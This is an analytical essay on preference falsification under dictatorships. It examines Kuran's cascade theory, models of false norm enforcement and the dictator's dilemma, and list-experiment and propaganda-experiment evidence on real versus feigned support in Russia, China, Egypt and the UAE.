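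Suppose a lawyer offers to hold a petition against the president, publish it only if at least nine of the ten people sign, and burn it otherwise. The nine can now all sign safely because none of them has to go first, even though they haven't changed their minds or learned anything new about the others' opinions. In Damascus, nine people would have had difficulty finding a lawyer they all trusted not to give the list to the security services.

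Shared jokes offered no such guarantee, because laughing at the president committed nobody to anything.

Separating actions from opinions makes the theory fit Syria better but also brings it closer to the view that fear explains everything. Protesting alone is dangerous mainly because of the police. If the police disappeared, most thresholds would presumably fall close to zero, and people would no longer need to count on one another. The theory is still compatible with Lawrence's point that a limited number of police are more frightening when everyone else obeys.

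### Why disbelievers police one another

So far, the citizens in the model only watch one another. Havel's greengrocer also had to worry about colleagues who would punish him for not displaying a slogan they didn't believe in themselves. It is harder to explain why people would go to the trouble of enforcing a norm they dislike than why they would comply with it.

The sociologists Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy built a computer model of this problem in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), named after Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes. A few of the simulated people are fanatics who support a norm. The great majority oppose it, but only weakly. Each person repeatedly decides whether to follow the norm and whether to press others to follow it, depending on the pressure from people around him. Enforcing takes effort, so it takes more pressure to make a disbeliever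 enforce the norm than follow it.

The fanatics never managed to spread the norm when everyone could see everyone else, but when people could see only their immediate neighbours, it could take hold in one place and spread, with disbelievers enforcing it on other disbelievers. This is mostly because a few fanatics can make up a much larger share of a small neighbourhood than of the whole population. Take a population of 1,000 with ten fanatics. If a man can see everyone, only 1 per cent of the people he sees are pressing him. If he sees only eight neighbours and three of them are fanatics, the figure is 37.5 per cent. That may be enough to make him give in and start pressing the neighbours on his other side, who then face more pressure themselves.

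Centola and his colleagues also found that adding ties between distant parts of the network made these cascades less likely, because the ties let people see that others elsewhere were not following the norm. If this holds for real societies, the fear of informers would have helped the Syrian regime, largely apart from any arrests, by limiting people to what they could see nearby. A comedy sketch that the whole country watched would have had the opposite effect.

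The model needs some fanatics to start the process, but Wedeen reports that even the people who wrote the official rhetoric did not believe it. Paid enforcers would work just as well, however, because neighbours respond to the pressure whether or not it is sincere. In a university, three ambitious administrators may be able to start the process without any fanatics.

Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Macy then looked for the same behaviour in people, in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). Participants tasted wines in the first experiment and judged an academic text in the second. In both, they saw ratings that seemed to come from the rest of the group, and many went along with ratings they would not have given on their own. One apparent member then disagreed with everybody else. Participants who had given in to the group criticised this dissenter when they had to evaluate the others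 publicly, but were kinder to him when their evaluations were private.

The researchers think that people who have conformed under pressure worry that others will notice, so they criticise the dissenter to make their conformity look sincere. A third experiment supported this, because observers judged people who enforced a norm to be more genuine supporters of it. This could easily become a vicious circle, in which each person's false enforcement makes the norm look more popular and so gives the next person more reason to enforce it.

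The stakes in these experiments were tiny. If people will criticise a stranger over a glass of wine, we would expect them to do it more readily to protect a career, although they might also be more reluctant to hurt a colleague. A bigger problem in applying the result to Syria is that enforcement can make someone look sincere only if observers think that some people are sincere. The security men who led stragglers out of classrooms at Damascus University in 1991 can't have convinced anyone that they adored the president, only that they were reliable. False enforcement of the kind seen in the wine experiment fits a society with a fair number of believers better than it fits Wedeen's Syria.

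A norm that people enforce in this way can also differ greatly from what they want. In a mathematical model by Michaeli and Spiro (2014), people with various private views pressure one another while taking positions in public. The resulting norm may be biased compared with the population's views, and a biased norm is often more stable than a representative one.

### What happens when beliefs about others change

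If people obey because of what they expect of others, changing those expectations should change what they do. In July and August 2018, researchers tested this in an online experiment with 895 Chinese internet users. They showed four groups different pieces of real propaganda: a slick one-minute video about China's achievements, an article praising the space programme, an article calling China the world's largest democracy, and an article claiming that the whole world was reading Xi Jinping's book. A fifth group saw none. Everyone then answered questions about the government and their own willingness to join a "collective walk", a well-known code for a protest. Finally, they guessed how an average person would have answered after seeing the same material.

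After the researchers adjusted for respondents' backgrounds and earlier attitudes, the propaganda raised respondents' own support for the government by 3.9 percentage points and their estimate of other people's support by 9.2 points. It did not change their own confidence in the government's ability to maintain stability, but it raised their estimate of other people's confidence by 6.7 points. They also thought it made others less willing to protest. So propaganda that mostly fails to persuade people may still make them think it has persuaded others.

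It is less clear that this kept anyone from protesting, because respondents who saw propaganda were about as willing to protest as those who saw none. The researchers argue that two effects cancelled out. By their estimates, the articles about space and Xi's book made people more willing to protest, perhaps by encouraging them to expect better of their officials, while the belief that others would stay at home made them less willing. The estimate of the second effect relies on a statistical method that assumes nothing else influenced both what people expected of others and what they would do themselves. Respondents also stated their own willingness before they guessed anyone else's. When the researchers tested whether people's own willingness affected their guesses about others, they found no effect, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

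Respondents who saw no propaganda rated the average person's support for the government lower than their own. They may have believed this, but a question about "an average person" also lets people express their own doubts fairly safely. Some of what the researchers measured as beliefs about others may therefore have been respondents' own opinions of the government.

In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues changed people's beliefs about others more directly. In four surveys in Russia, they gave some respondents information that put President Vladimir Putin's popularity in a negative light and others information that put it in a positive light, then asked whether they supported him. In the largest survey, with more than 16,000 respondents, 56 per cent of those who got neither version said they supported him. The negative version reduced this share by 11 points. The positive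 version had no effect, possibly because most people already thought he was popular.

Kuran's theory suggests that some people had been pretending to support Putin, and felt freer to stop once they heard that others didn't support him either. Buckley and colleagues checked this with a list experiment, which estimates support without any respondent having to state it individually. The negative version reduced support by 12 points there too. If people had only become more honest, support should have fallen in the direct question but not in the list experiment. Some of them seem to have really liked Putin less when they thought he was less popular.

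Hundreds of respondents gave answers in the list experiment that made little sense. Some, for example, said that they supported at most one of three foreign leaders and then that they supported all four people on a list of those three and Putin. The researchers removed about 11 per cent of the sample for reasons like this. With everyone included, estimated support for Putin rises from 56 to 72 per cent, but the effect of the negative version, which is what matters here, hardly changes, at 13 points.

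This is a problem for the simplest version of Kuran's model, which treats private preferences as fixed. Kuran argued in other work that public falsehoods gradually distort what people want in private, but in these surveys a few sentences were enough to change private support. If private support depends on perceived support, then when a ruler starts to look unpopular, opposing him becomes safer and more people want to do it. The same dependence protects him as long as he looks popular, which gives him a reason to hold marches even if everyone already knows how strong he is.

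### What the ruler doesn't know

Preference falsification also misleads the ruler. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a dictator, the less they tell him about what they think. He concluded that a more powerful dictator has "more reason" to be afraid, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, who looked shocked when a crowd he was addressing in Bucharest in December 1989 jeered.

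They doubt that Wintrobe's conclusion follows. Repression makes praise less informative, but it also makes it cheaper for the ruler to call out the security forces, who are already trained and on the payroll. In their model, a ruler hears how the public seems to feel about him and decides whether to mobilise these forces. The opposition, which has heard the same thing, then decides whether to challenge him. He falls only if he is unpopular, he has not mobilised the forces and the opposition challenges him.

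A numerical example shows how the dilemma appears and disappears. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular, and that the opposition will challenge him unless it is at least 70 per cent sure that he is. People always cheer a popular ruler, but they cheer an unpopular one only when they are falsifying their preferences, which they do more often as repression increases.

In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might hear cheers 20 per cent of the time. When there are cheers, the probability that he really is popular is

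0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.77.

This is enough to put off the opposition, so he can stay in power without mobilising and has no dilemma.

In a moderately repressive regime, an unpopular ruler might hear cheers 60 per cent of the time. Cheers therefore raise the probability that a ruler is popular only to 0.53, and the opposition will challenge him if he does nothing. If the loss from mobilising is half the value he places on staying in power, he is slightly better off gambling that the cheers are sincere, and he will lose power nearly half the time. In a very repressive regime, where an unpopular ruler hears cheers 90 per cent of the time and the loss from mobilising is only a tenth of the value of power, he ignores the cheers and calls out the troops, which keeps him safe even though he doesn't know whether he is popular. Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds best for rulers of moderately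 repressive regimes.

These rulers can improve their chances by holding an election that they might lose. Suppose the ruler of the moderately repressive regime arranges a vote that he always wins if he is popular and wins by fraud 48 per cent of the time if he isn't. His chance of surviving rises from 53 to 75 per cent. The opposition knows about the fraud, but after a win it is 70 per cent sure that he is popular, which is just enough to keep it at home. If fraud were any more likely, a win would no longer be convincing enough to do so.

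Assad's 1991 referendum could not have worked this way, since he would have won it whatever Syrians thought of him. In the model, a ruler who can rely on his security forces, as Assad could, doesn't need a believable election, but the model doesn't explain why he would hold one that isn't believable.

The argument has become more cautious. An earlier version by Gehlbach and Luo (2022) concluded that the dilemma disappears if the dictator can adjust punishments to produce whatever level of self-censorship he likes. In the 2024 paper, he faces a real dilemma that elections can ease, and holding them may lead him to choose more repression or less, depending on how easily he can build up his security forces. The abstract of the published version (2025) emphasises that manipulating information can allow for more repression.

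The model also makes two assumptions that matter for regimes like Assad's. It assumes that the opposition is a single actor, which leaves out the problem of people who can't count on one another. A ruler facing ten frightened individuals is safer than one facing an organisation that can act as soon as it is 31 per cent sure he is unpopular. The model also assumes that the ruler learns only what the opposition learns, but real dictators have informers and secret surveys. Kuran notes in *Now out of Never* that the Czechoslovak government published a bulletin of opinion research for its pollsters, every issue of which warned them not to show it even to their "friends and acquaintances".

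Such a survey could give the government some idea of how many people disliked it, if respondents trusted the pollster enough to say so. It was much less likely to show how many of them would come to Wenceslas Square if a hundred thousand others were already there, since most had never had to make that decision.

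## Do citizens disbelieve? The case for real support and the survey evidence

Every explanation so far assumes that many people who praise a ruler don't mean it. If most of them do like him, there is much less to explain. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), argues that people from democracies find such support hard to imagine and tend to think that anyone who supports a dictator must be frightened or brainwashed. He once held a similar view. In 2006 he and a co-author wrote that dictators are dictators "because they cannot win elections", a claim he now takes back.

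### What rulers provide

Przeworski writes that many recent models of dictatorship leave out rulers' efforts to improve conditions in their countries. The ruler in these models receives good or bad news about the country and then decides only what to censor, what to explain away and whom to repress. Real dictators also try to raise incomes, build armies and win international sports competitions, and people notice. Peasants in Chongqing, in south-western China, who have moved into well-kept city apartments and seen their incomes double every five years can tell that they are better off without hearing it on the news. Przeworski knows of no case in which controlling information saved a ruler who would otherwise have fallen.

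People may also value order, or feel proud when their country expands. Some welcome repression, as long as it falls on others. When the Nazi government kept Jews out of certain professions, other Germans could take the jobs. Many Soviet workers and peasants seem to have supported Stalin's purges of officials. So the massacre in Hama could have terrified some Syrians and reassured others, such as those who feared the Muslim Brotherhood.

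These examples make sincere support plausible, but they don't show how common it is. Przeworski himself says we can't tell from quiet streets whether people are content or afraid. Higher incomes also don't explain the portraits and slogans, just as welfare spending didn't explain them in Syria.

Some experimental evidence suggests that economic performance affects support for the government. The Moscow Times' *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rally Around the Flag in Russia* (2024) describes a survey experiment that reminded some Russians how poorly the economy had done since 2014. Those who were reminded reported sharply lower support, whether they were Putin's supporters or his critics. If everyone had been giving the safe answer, the reminder should have made no difference, because the safe answer was the same with or without it. At least some respondents were therefore saying what they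 thought, though we can't tell from the experiment how many.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers often use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their views from pollsters. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) describe one they ran in Russia in January 2015, ten months after the annexation of Crimea. They randomly divided about 1,600 people into two groups. One group saw the names of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, who led parties that officially opposed the government but didn't threaten it. The other group saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin's. Interviewers asked people how many of the listed politicians they supported, but not which ones.

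People who saw three names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who saw four supported 1.92. Because chance had decided who saw which list, the two groups should have liked the first three men about equally. The rest of the difference is due to Putin:

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

A list experiment that placed Putin alongside three party leaders implies that 81 per cent of Russians supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they did, and the five-point gap could be due to chance. A second list, which replaced the party leaders with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, gave 79 per cent.

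A respondent who says "two" is safe, because nobody can tell whether Putin is one of the two. But if someone supports none of the four men, the truthful answer is "none", which reveals that he doesn't support Putin. If he says "one" instead, the estimate of Putin's support will be too high. Frye and colleagues looked for this problem and found little sign that it affected their results much.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because only half the respondents see Putin's name and their opinion of him is mixed up with their opinions of three other people. The true figure behind the 81 per cent could easily have been anywhere from 70 to 91. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects some figures in a large review of list experiments, gives a rule of thumb. With 1,000 respondents, asking directly gets closer to the truth unless dishonest answers distort the result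 by more than 5.6 percentage points.

### Artificial deflation and the Castro test

A list experiment can also underestimate support when everyone answers honestly, because people tend to undercount more as a list gets longer. Researchers call this artificial deflation. Suppose one in twenty people who see four names overlooks one politician they support, and nobody who sees three names does. The average for the longer list would fall by 0.05, lowering the estimate of Putin's support by five percentage points, which is enough to produce the whole gap of January 2015.

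To measure deflation, the tendency of list experiments to underestimate support, Frye and colleagues ran a "placebo" experiment on Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. All respondents saw a list containing the Belarusian president Alexander Lukashenko, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela, and half also saw Castro's name. When interviewers asked directly, 60 per cent said they supported Castro. The list estimate was nine points lower, and fear of Castro is very unlikely to explain the difference. The gaps for Putin in the same month, March 2015, were similar, at eight and nine points, and Frye and colleagues concluded that his popularity was largely real.

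If f is the share of people who falsely claim to support Putin and d is the amount by which the longer list deflates measured support, the gap is f + d for Putin and only d for Castro. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves f, but only if the deflation is the same for both men.

### Putin's popularity from 2020 to 2022

Frye and colleagues repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022, and the results were much harder to interpret. In late 2020, only 63 per cent of respondents said directly that they supported Putin. This is some evidence against universal pretence, since more than a third were willing to withhold the loyal answer from an interviewer at their door. The list estimates of 2020 and 2021 were 9 to 23 points lower still, and several were well under half.

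But the gaps for the placebo figures had grown too. Frye and colleagues used Castro as well as the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist candidate. The table pairs the list for each of them with a similar list that included Putin. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

| Survey | Putin: direct, list, gap | Placebo: direct, list, gap | Putin's gap minus placebo gap |
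|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 88, 79, 9 | Castro: 60, 51, 9 | 0 |
| March 2021 | 63, 44, 19 | Castro: 56, 34, 22 | −3 |
| June 2021 | 69, 48, 21 | Brezhnev: 61, 39, 22 | −1 |
| June 2021 | 69, 46, 23 | Grudinin: 30, 18, 12 | 11 |
| June 2022 | 84, 63, 21 | Castro: 54, 40, 14 | 7 |
| June 2022 (statements) | 84, 55, 29 | Castro: 54, 23, 31 | −2 |

In the last row, the other items were statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" instead of politicians' names. Deflation was even worse with these items, so the problem isn't limited to lists of politicians.

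The final column averages only 2, but most of the gaps could be off by about ten points in either direction, and the difference between two gaps is even less certain. If one Russian in ten was falsely claiming to support Putin, these experiments could easily have missed it.

Frye and colleagues also asked about Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader arrested in January 2021 on his return to Russia. His supporters had an obvious reason to keep quiet, so list estimates of his support should have been higher than direct ones. The list estimates were 15 to 23 per cent, about the same as the direct estimates of 20 to 22 per cent.

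Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the longer lists lowered the estimates for every politician. The alternative is that Russians hid their dislike of Castro and Brezhnev about as much as their dislike of Putin, but had nothing to hide about Navalny. If the lists did lower all the estimates, Putin was roughly as popular as the polls showed, and Navalny was more popular. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, they also consider the possibility that this deflation might vary unpredictably from one politician to the next. In that case, list experiments could not measure how popular any of them was.

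The explanation Frye and colleagues prefer is probably right, but nobody knows why deflation increased so much since 2015. The interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, but the researchers can't say why that would matter. Castro and Brezhnev may also be imperfect placebos, because a nervous respondent who wants to seem patriotic might think it safest to approve of a Soviet leader and a Soviet ally. This wouldn't explain the gap for Grudinin, who had run against Putin.

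Changes over time are easier to interpret than levels, as long as deflation stays the same. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a period that included the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points in both the direct question and the list with the historical leaders. If the new supporters had mostly been pretending, the direct figure should have risen much more than the list figure.

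Even a perfect list experiment reaches only people who agree to an interview. The cooperation rate fell from 54 per cent in June 2021 to 43 per cent in June 2022. If those who dropped out were mostly opponents of the war, part of the apparent rise in support came from a change in who answered.

### Who rallied to Putin after Crimea

Hale (2021), in *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?*, used a survey of about a thousand Russians interviewed in both 2012 and 2015 to study "ralliers", people who hadn't claimed in 2012 to have voted for Putin that year but said in 2015 that they would vote for him. He found that three quarters of them were dissembling to some degree.

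The dissembling Hale measured was about the past. In 2015 these people said they had voted for Putin in 2012, which contradicted what they had told the interviewer at the time. They may have wanted to look as though they had always supported him, or they may have misremembered. Costik (2022), in *Increased but Insincere Support?*, explains that Hale concluded they were doing it on purpose after running a list experiment, which was designed to let people answer freely. Frye and colleagues later used the same kind of list for the statement experiment that gave a 31-point gap for Castro. Hale's list had four other items and theirs had three, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the Castro result makes a gap from such a list weaker evidence of lying.

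Someone who lies about the past can also be sincere about the present. A football fan who discovers a club after it wins the cup may claim to have followed it since childhood, but he does now like the club. Hale tested whether this was true of the dissemblers with a question about how much people trusted Putin on a scale from 0 to 10. For a random half of respondents, the question ended with the words "now that Crimea has rejoined the Russian Federation". If the annexation had won the dissemblers over, this reminder should have raised their trust.

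The reminder raised trust among the 277 people whom Hale classed as sincere supporters, even though their scores were already above 9. Among the 97 dissemblers it had no significant effect, and their average was slightly lower with the reminder than without it. Hale thinks this favours the view that the dissemblers were also pretending to support Putin in 2015, but he calls the result "far from definitive" because the group was so small. Alternatively, people whom Crimea had won over may already have been thinking about it without the reminder.

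The "three quarters" applies only to those who rallied to Putin after the annexation, not to all his supporters. According to Costik, his support rose from 60 to 80 per cent of the population after the annexation. If the ralliers made up those 20 points, the dissemblers were about 15 per cent of the population. Even if all of them were pretending, Putin would still have had the support of 65 per cent, assuming his earlier supporters were sincere. A gap of 15 points is also within the margin of error of each of the list experiments that Frye and colleagues ran in 2015, although the Castro test makes so large a gap less likely. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline findings do.

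Hale explains the surge as a cascade of the kind Kuran described, but in the government's favour. Early messages of support make backing the leader look normal, so people who care about fitting in say they back him too, which makes him look more popular still. The share of Russians who thought a majority approved of Putin rose from 47 per cent in 2012 to 84 per cent in 2015. People who thought so in 2015 were about 31 percentage points more likely to have rallied behind him than similar people who didn't.

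However, when Hale compared sincere and dissembling ralliers separately with people who had stayed in opposition, he found that believing a majority backed Putin was about equally associated with both kinds of rallying. This fits the Russian surveys in which hearing that Putin was unpopular made people like him less. Social pressure may change some people's minds and lead others only to hide their views. The cause may also run the other way, because people who have come to like a president may assume that most others like him too.

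### Hidden opposition in China

Direct surveys in China produce even higher numbers. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) cites a 2018 survey in which 94.6 per cent of respondents said they trusted the national government. Researchers have checked such figures with list experiments, and their estimates of pretence range from almost none to a great deal. Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in a nationally representative face-to-face survey in 2012–13 and found a gap of only four points between direct and indirect answers. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg 2018) reports gaps of 16 to 22 points in four online list experiments. Self-censorship was highest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

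The largest gaps between direct answers and list estimates come from two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. When asked directly in the June survey, 94 per cent agreed that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91 per cent that the government worked for the people, and 86 per cent that China's system of government was best. In the list experiments, between 65 and 70 per cent supported Xi, about 65 per cent thought the government worked for the people, and just over half thought the system was best. The researchers regard even these estimates as upper limits, because some respondents may have doubted that anything they did online was anonymous.

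They also concluded that preference falsification was nearly three times as common in China as in Russia. But they compared their results with the Russian experiments of 2015, which found a gap of about seven points. By 2021 the gaps in Russia were around 20 points, and Frye and colleagues think most of this was deflation. If the Chinese lists deflated support by 22 points, as the Russian list did for Castro in March 2021, the gap for Xi would almost disappear.

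We can't just subtract those 22 points, though, because the Russian surveys were face to face and the Chinese ones were online. Frye and colleagues mention a similar online experiment in Russia that erred in the opposite direction, inflating Putin's support. Researchers would have to test the Chinese lists separately for deflation.

In 2018 Nicholson and Huang asked 1,602 internet users how many groups on a list they trusted. Every list included neighbours, colleagues, drug users and the police. Some respondents' lists also included the central government, and others' included the local government. Trust in the central government was 90.4 per cent when respondents were asked directly but 76.7 per cent when estimated from the lists, a gap of 13.7 points. For the local government, the figures were 72.3 and 67 per cent, a gap of only 5.3 points.

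Both lists were one item longer than the control list, so deflation should have lowered both estimates by a similar amount. Even if deflation explained the whole 5.3-point gap for local government, about eight points of the central government gap would need another explanation, such as fear. The estimates are too imprecise to rely heavily on that eight-point figure, but they suggest that deflation was fairly small in this survey.

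Nicholson and Huang found the largest gap when they asked about a specific decision, the removal of the presidential term limit a few weeks earlier. Excluding neutral answers, 59.6 per cent said directly that they supported it, but the list estimate was 22.6 points lower, at 37 per cent. Respondents therefore seem to have been willing to disapprove indirectly of something the leadership had just done. Nicholson and Huang think this makes the majority trust in the central government more believable, because people who objected to the removal could have expressed distrust of the government in the same way.

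In the 2020 surveys, only 8 per cent of people who said directly that they wouldn't protest gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting. Deflation lowers list-experiment estimates, so it can't have produced this increase.

Careless answers might have, because they push every estimate towards 50 per cent. Someone who picks a number at random from a list of three items will average 1.5, and from a list of four he will average 2. The difference is 0.5, whatever the sensitive item is. All the main estimates from 2020 did move towards 50 per cent. But if a fifth of the respondents had answered at random, the 94 per cent for Xi would have become

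0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 50 = 85 per cent,

which is still far above the list estimate. To bring it down to 67 per cent, about three in five respondents would have had to answer at random. The researchers had also left out the people who finished fastest and slowest. Carelessness and deflation together could account for a good part of the gap for Xi, but carelessness can't easily explain so many people admitting to fear.

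Some of the overstatement may be closer to politeness. Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adjust their behaviour to make a good impression were more likely than others to exaggerate their trust in the central government. They still think fear is the main reason for the exaggeration.

*Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives an average gap of 14.2 points across 21 studies in authoritarian countries where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support. It estimates a 50 per cent chance that the true gap in a further study would fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points. Subtracting 14 points from an approval rating of 80 or 90 per cent would still leave a large majority.

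### Implicit attitudes in Egypt

Researchers have also tried to measure support without relying on deliberate answers. In an implicit association test, people press keys to sort words and images as fast as they can. Someone who associates a president with good things should be quicker when his picture shares a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. *Implicit attitudes toward an authoritarian regime* (2019) reports such a test of Egyptians' attitudes towards President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. About 58 per cent of participants had positive implicit attitudes towards him.

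People's stated views of Sisi were also less closely related to their implicit attitudes than in comparable studies of democratic leaders, which suggests that some were managing the impression they made. Government employees and Coptic Christians were especially likely to speak well of him while having neutral or negative implicit attitudes. Some of these government employees were probably pretending, but a Copt who feared Islamist rule might have disliked Sisi and still sincerely preferred him to the alternative, as many Syrian Christians preferred Assad. An earlier version of *Implicit attitudes toward an authoritarian regime* found the reverse among students, who criticised Sisi despite having more positive implicit attitudes, perhaps to manage the impression they made on other students.

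It isn't clear that a quick association is more genuine than a considered answer. People might link a president with pleasant words because they like him, because they have seen him on television next to flags and smiling children for years, or because they have learned that it is dangerous not to. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, found that Chinese people also had implicit trust in their government, but this was unrelated to the trust they reported. If the two are unrelated, the implicit measure can't be used to correct the stated one.

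In a nationwide list experiment in Egypt in the summer of 2014, a year after the army had overthrown the elected president, 35 per cent of respondents opposed military rule when they could do so anonymously, significantly more than when interviewers asked them outright. Egyptians are more open about some complaints. In September 2025, about 72 per cent described the economic situation as bad or very bad, according to Arab Barometer's *Egypt Report*. Complaining about prices is presumably safer than complaining about President Sisi, so we can't infer from this whether they would be equally frank about him.

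### What these methods miss

These studies measure whether people support, trust or like a ruler, but not whether they believe official propaganda about him, which is what Wedeen's account of the cult depends on. A researcher could test a claim like the one about Assad's skill in pharmacy in a list experiment, but the closest item in these surveys is the statement that China's system of government is best. A person could sincerely accept that statement and still disbelieve the evening news.

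Przeworski doubts that "belief" is always the right word for what people have. He once heard a friend ask a dean at the University of Havana, who taught Marx's *Capital*, whether she thought it was true. She looked blank and replied, "It is in the program, so I teach it." He also tells a Polish joke about a party meeting where everyone but Comrade Kowalski has given an opinion on American imperialism. When the secretary asks whether he has one, Kowalski says he does, but he doesn't know if he agrees with it. A survey would record an answer from both the dean and Kowalski, and neither answer would be exactly a lie. But there were also true believers, such as a lifelong friend of Przeworski's who would still say, after half a litre of vodka, that the Party was always right.

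Support can also depend on what people think is possible. Przeworski writes that most people in communist Poland opposed the regime, but nobody thought it could fall, because the Soviet army wouldn't allow it. A list experiment can reveal hidden opposition, but not what people would want if they thought they had a choice.

These surveys come from countries where researchers could work. Both Hafez and Bashar al-Assad controlled what people could say to strangers much more tightly than Putin did in 2015, and no comparable data exist for Syria under Hafez. The evidence of Syrian disbelief is still Wedeen's interviews, the jokes and visitors' reports. The surveys from elsewhere don't contradict that evidence, because their questions weren't about belief. A new poll couldn't supply the missing data, even though Syrians have been able to speak more freely since 2024, because respondents would be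 recalling what they thought at least 25 years ago.

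## Do displays of power deter dissent? The experiments

Even a ruler whom two thirds of citizens sincerely support has to worry about the other third. According to Huang's theory, displays of power deter these people from protesting. His survey of students couldn't settle whether this is true, because a cautious student may both learn the official answers and avoid protests. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to see either a display or something neutral, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the display.

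Researchers have run experiments of this kind in at least six countries. In most of them, people who saw a display of power became less willing to protest, but in the United States they became more willing, and in the United Arab Emirates the display had no apparent effect.

### Portraits in Abu Dhabi

While in Abu Dhabi for a workshop, the political scientist Sarah Bush and three colleagues noticed oversized pictures of the country's leaders on buildings and along the roads. Bush told Dolan (2016), in *Scientists investigate*, that they began to wonder whether the pictures made people more obedient. Bush, Erlich and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Authoritarian Iconography*, proposed that the pictures could do so by making the ruler seem legitimate, by reminding people that loyalty is rewarded, or by reminding them that disloyalty is punished.

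The researchers brought 123 adult residents to a laboratory at New York University's campus in the city. They flashed official portraits of the president, Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, at randomly chosen participants, too quickly for them to notice consciously. They found no meaningful effect on how likely participants were to comply with the regime or to support it.

A journal had agreed to publish this study before anyone collected the data. In *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) describe how they edited a special issue for which reviewers judged only the theory and the design. They accepted three of 19 submissions. Journals usually prefer striking results, so we would expect some failed experiments on propaganda to have gone unpublished. This one had to be published whatever it found, which is a reason to take it seriously. A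 drawback was that the study's researchers stuck to the accepted plan even after they started to think of useful changes, as they told the politics site Good Authority.

Findley and colleagues report that the researchers ran further tests and concluded that the small sample probably didn't explain the result. That may be right for large effects, but it is doubtful for modest ones. In China, Huang later found a fall in willingness to protest of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If half of the 123 participants saw the portraits, a simple comparison of the two halves would detect an effect of that size less than a third of the time.

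The speed of the flash matters more. Huang's theory requires people to infer the government's strength from the picture, and Wedeen's requires them to learn from it what to say. They can do neither if they don't notice the picture. The experiment therefore tested something closer to advertising, in which repeated exposure affects people without their thinking about it.

The participants had also been passing portraits of their rulers for as long as they had lived there, so the laboratory tested only the effect of seeing the president's face one more time. If the portraits in the streets had already made everyone more obedient, both groups would have arrived equally obedient, and comparing them would reveal little about the effect of that earlier exposure.

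This defence is reasonable but a little too convenient, because anyone who believes portraits deter dissent could use it to dismiss any experiment that finds no effect in a country that has them. Chinese internet users also live among official messages, yet they reacted to a few more. Researchers could better test how portraits affect people who are used to them by studying what happens when the portraits come down.

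Venezuela may offer a chance to do this. American special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and the interim government has since been taking down his murals and posters. Latin America Reports' *Why is Delcy Rodríguez's government erasing Nicolás Maduro's image across Venezuela?* (2026) describes the removal as gradual, with toll roads and financial institutions among the places affected. If some towns lost their murals months before others for reasons unrelated to politics, comparing them could be informative. But everyone in Venezuela knows Maduro has gone, so the comparison would show only the effect that a leader's portraits still have after he loses power.

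### Huang's three messages

In April 2016, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese website where users do small tasks for money. They answered anonymously on a server in the United States. He randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups each read one piece of real propaganda, and the fourth read none.

One group saw a poem called "General Secretary, the Sight of Your Back and the Look of My Eyes", in which an editor at Xinhua, the state news agency, celebrated Xi Jinping's tour of the state media two months earlier. The group also saw a photograph of the sign that had greeted Xi at the state broadcaster: "Central Television is surnamed Party; absolutely loyal; please inspect us." A second group read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly objected to Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. The third group read that 95 per cent of overseas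 viewers had been satisfied with that year's televised New Year gala, a four-hour show that Chinese internet users had widely ridiculed.

Everyone then answered questions about China and its government, and said how willing they were to join a protest. Huang scored five of the answers from 0 to 1 and added them into an index of attitudes, which runs from 0 to 5. People who had read propaganda scored 0.188 lower on the index than people who hadn't. They thought less of the country's situation and of the government, and were more interested in moving abroad. They were also less willing to protest, by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1.

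After receiving the messages, Huang's participants liked the government less but were also less willing to protest against it. Most explanations of propaganda predict that these two measures will move in opposite directions. Messages that persuaded people should have improved attitudes and reduced willingness to protest, while messages that merely annoyed them should have done the reverse. The actual result is what we would expect if participants had learned, or remembered, how powerful the government was.

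The two results are also evidence against the idea that participants were simply being careful. If the state's political material had made them worry about who was reading their answers, they should have become more polite about the government as well as less willing to protest, but they became ruder. The results don't rule out caution entirely, since admitting that you would join a protest is riskier than admitting that you are dissatisfied.

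Huang's estimated effects are small and uncertain. The estimate for protest has a standard error of 0.028, so the data are consistent with a true fall of anywhere from about 0.014 to 0.124. A fall of 0.014 would hardly matter, while 0.124 is an eighth of the scale. For the attitude index, the range is 0.04 to 0.34 on a scale five times as long.

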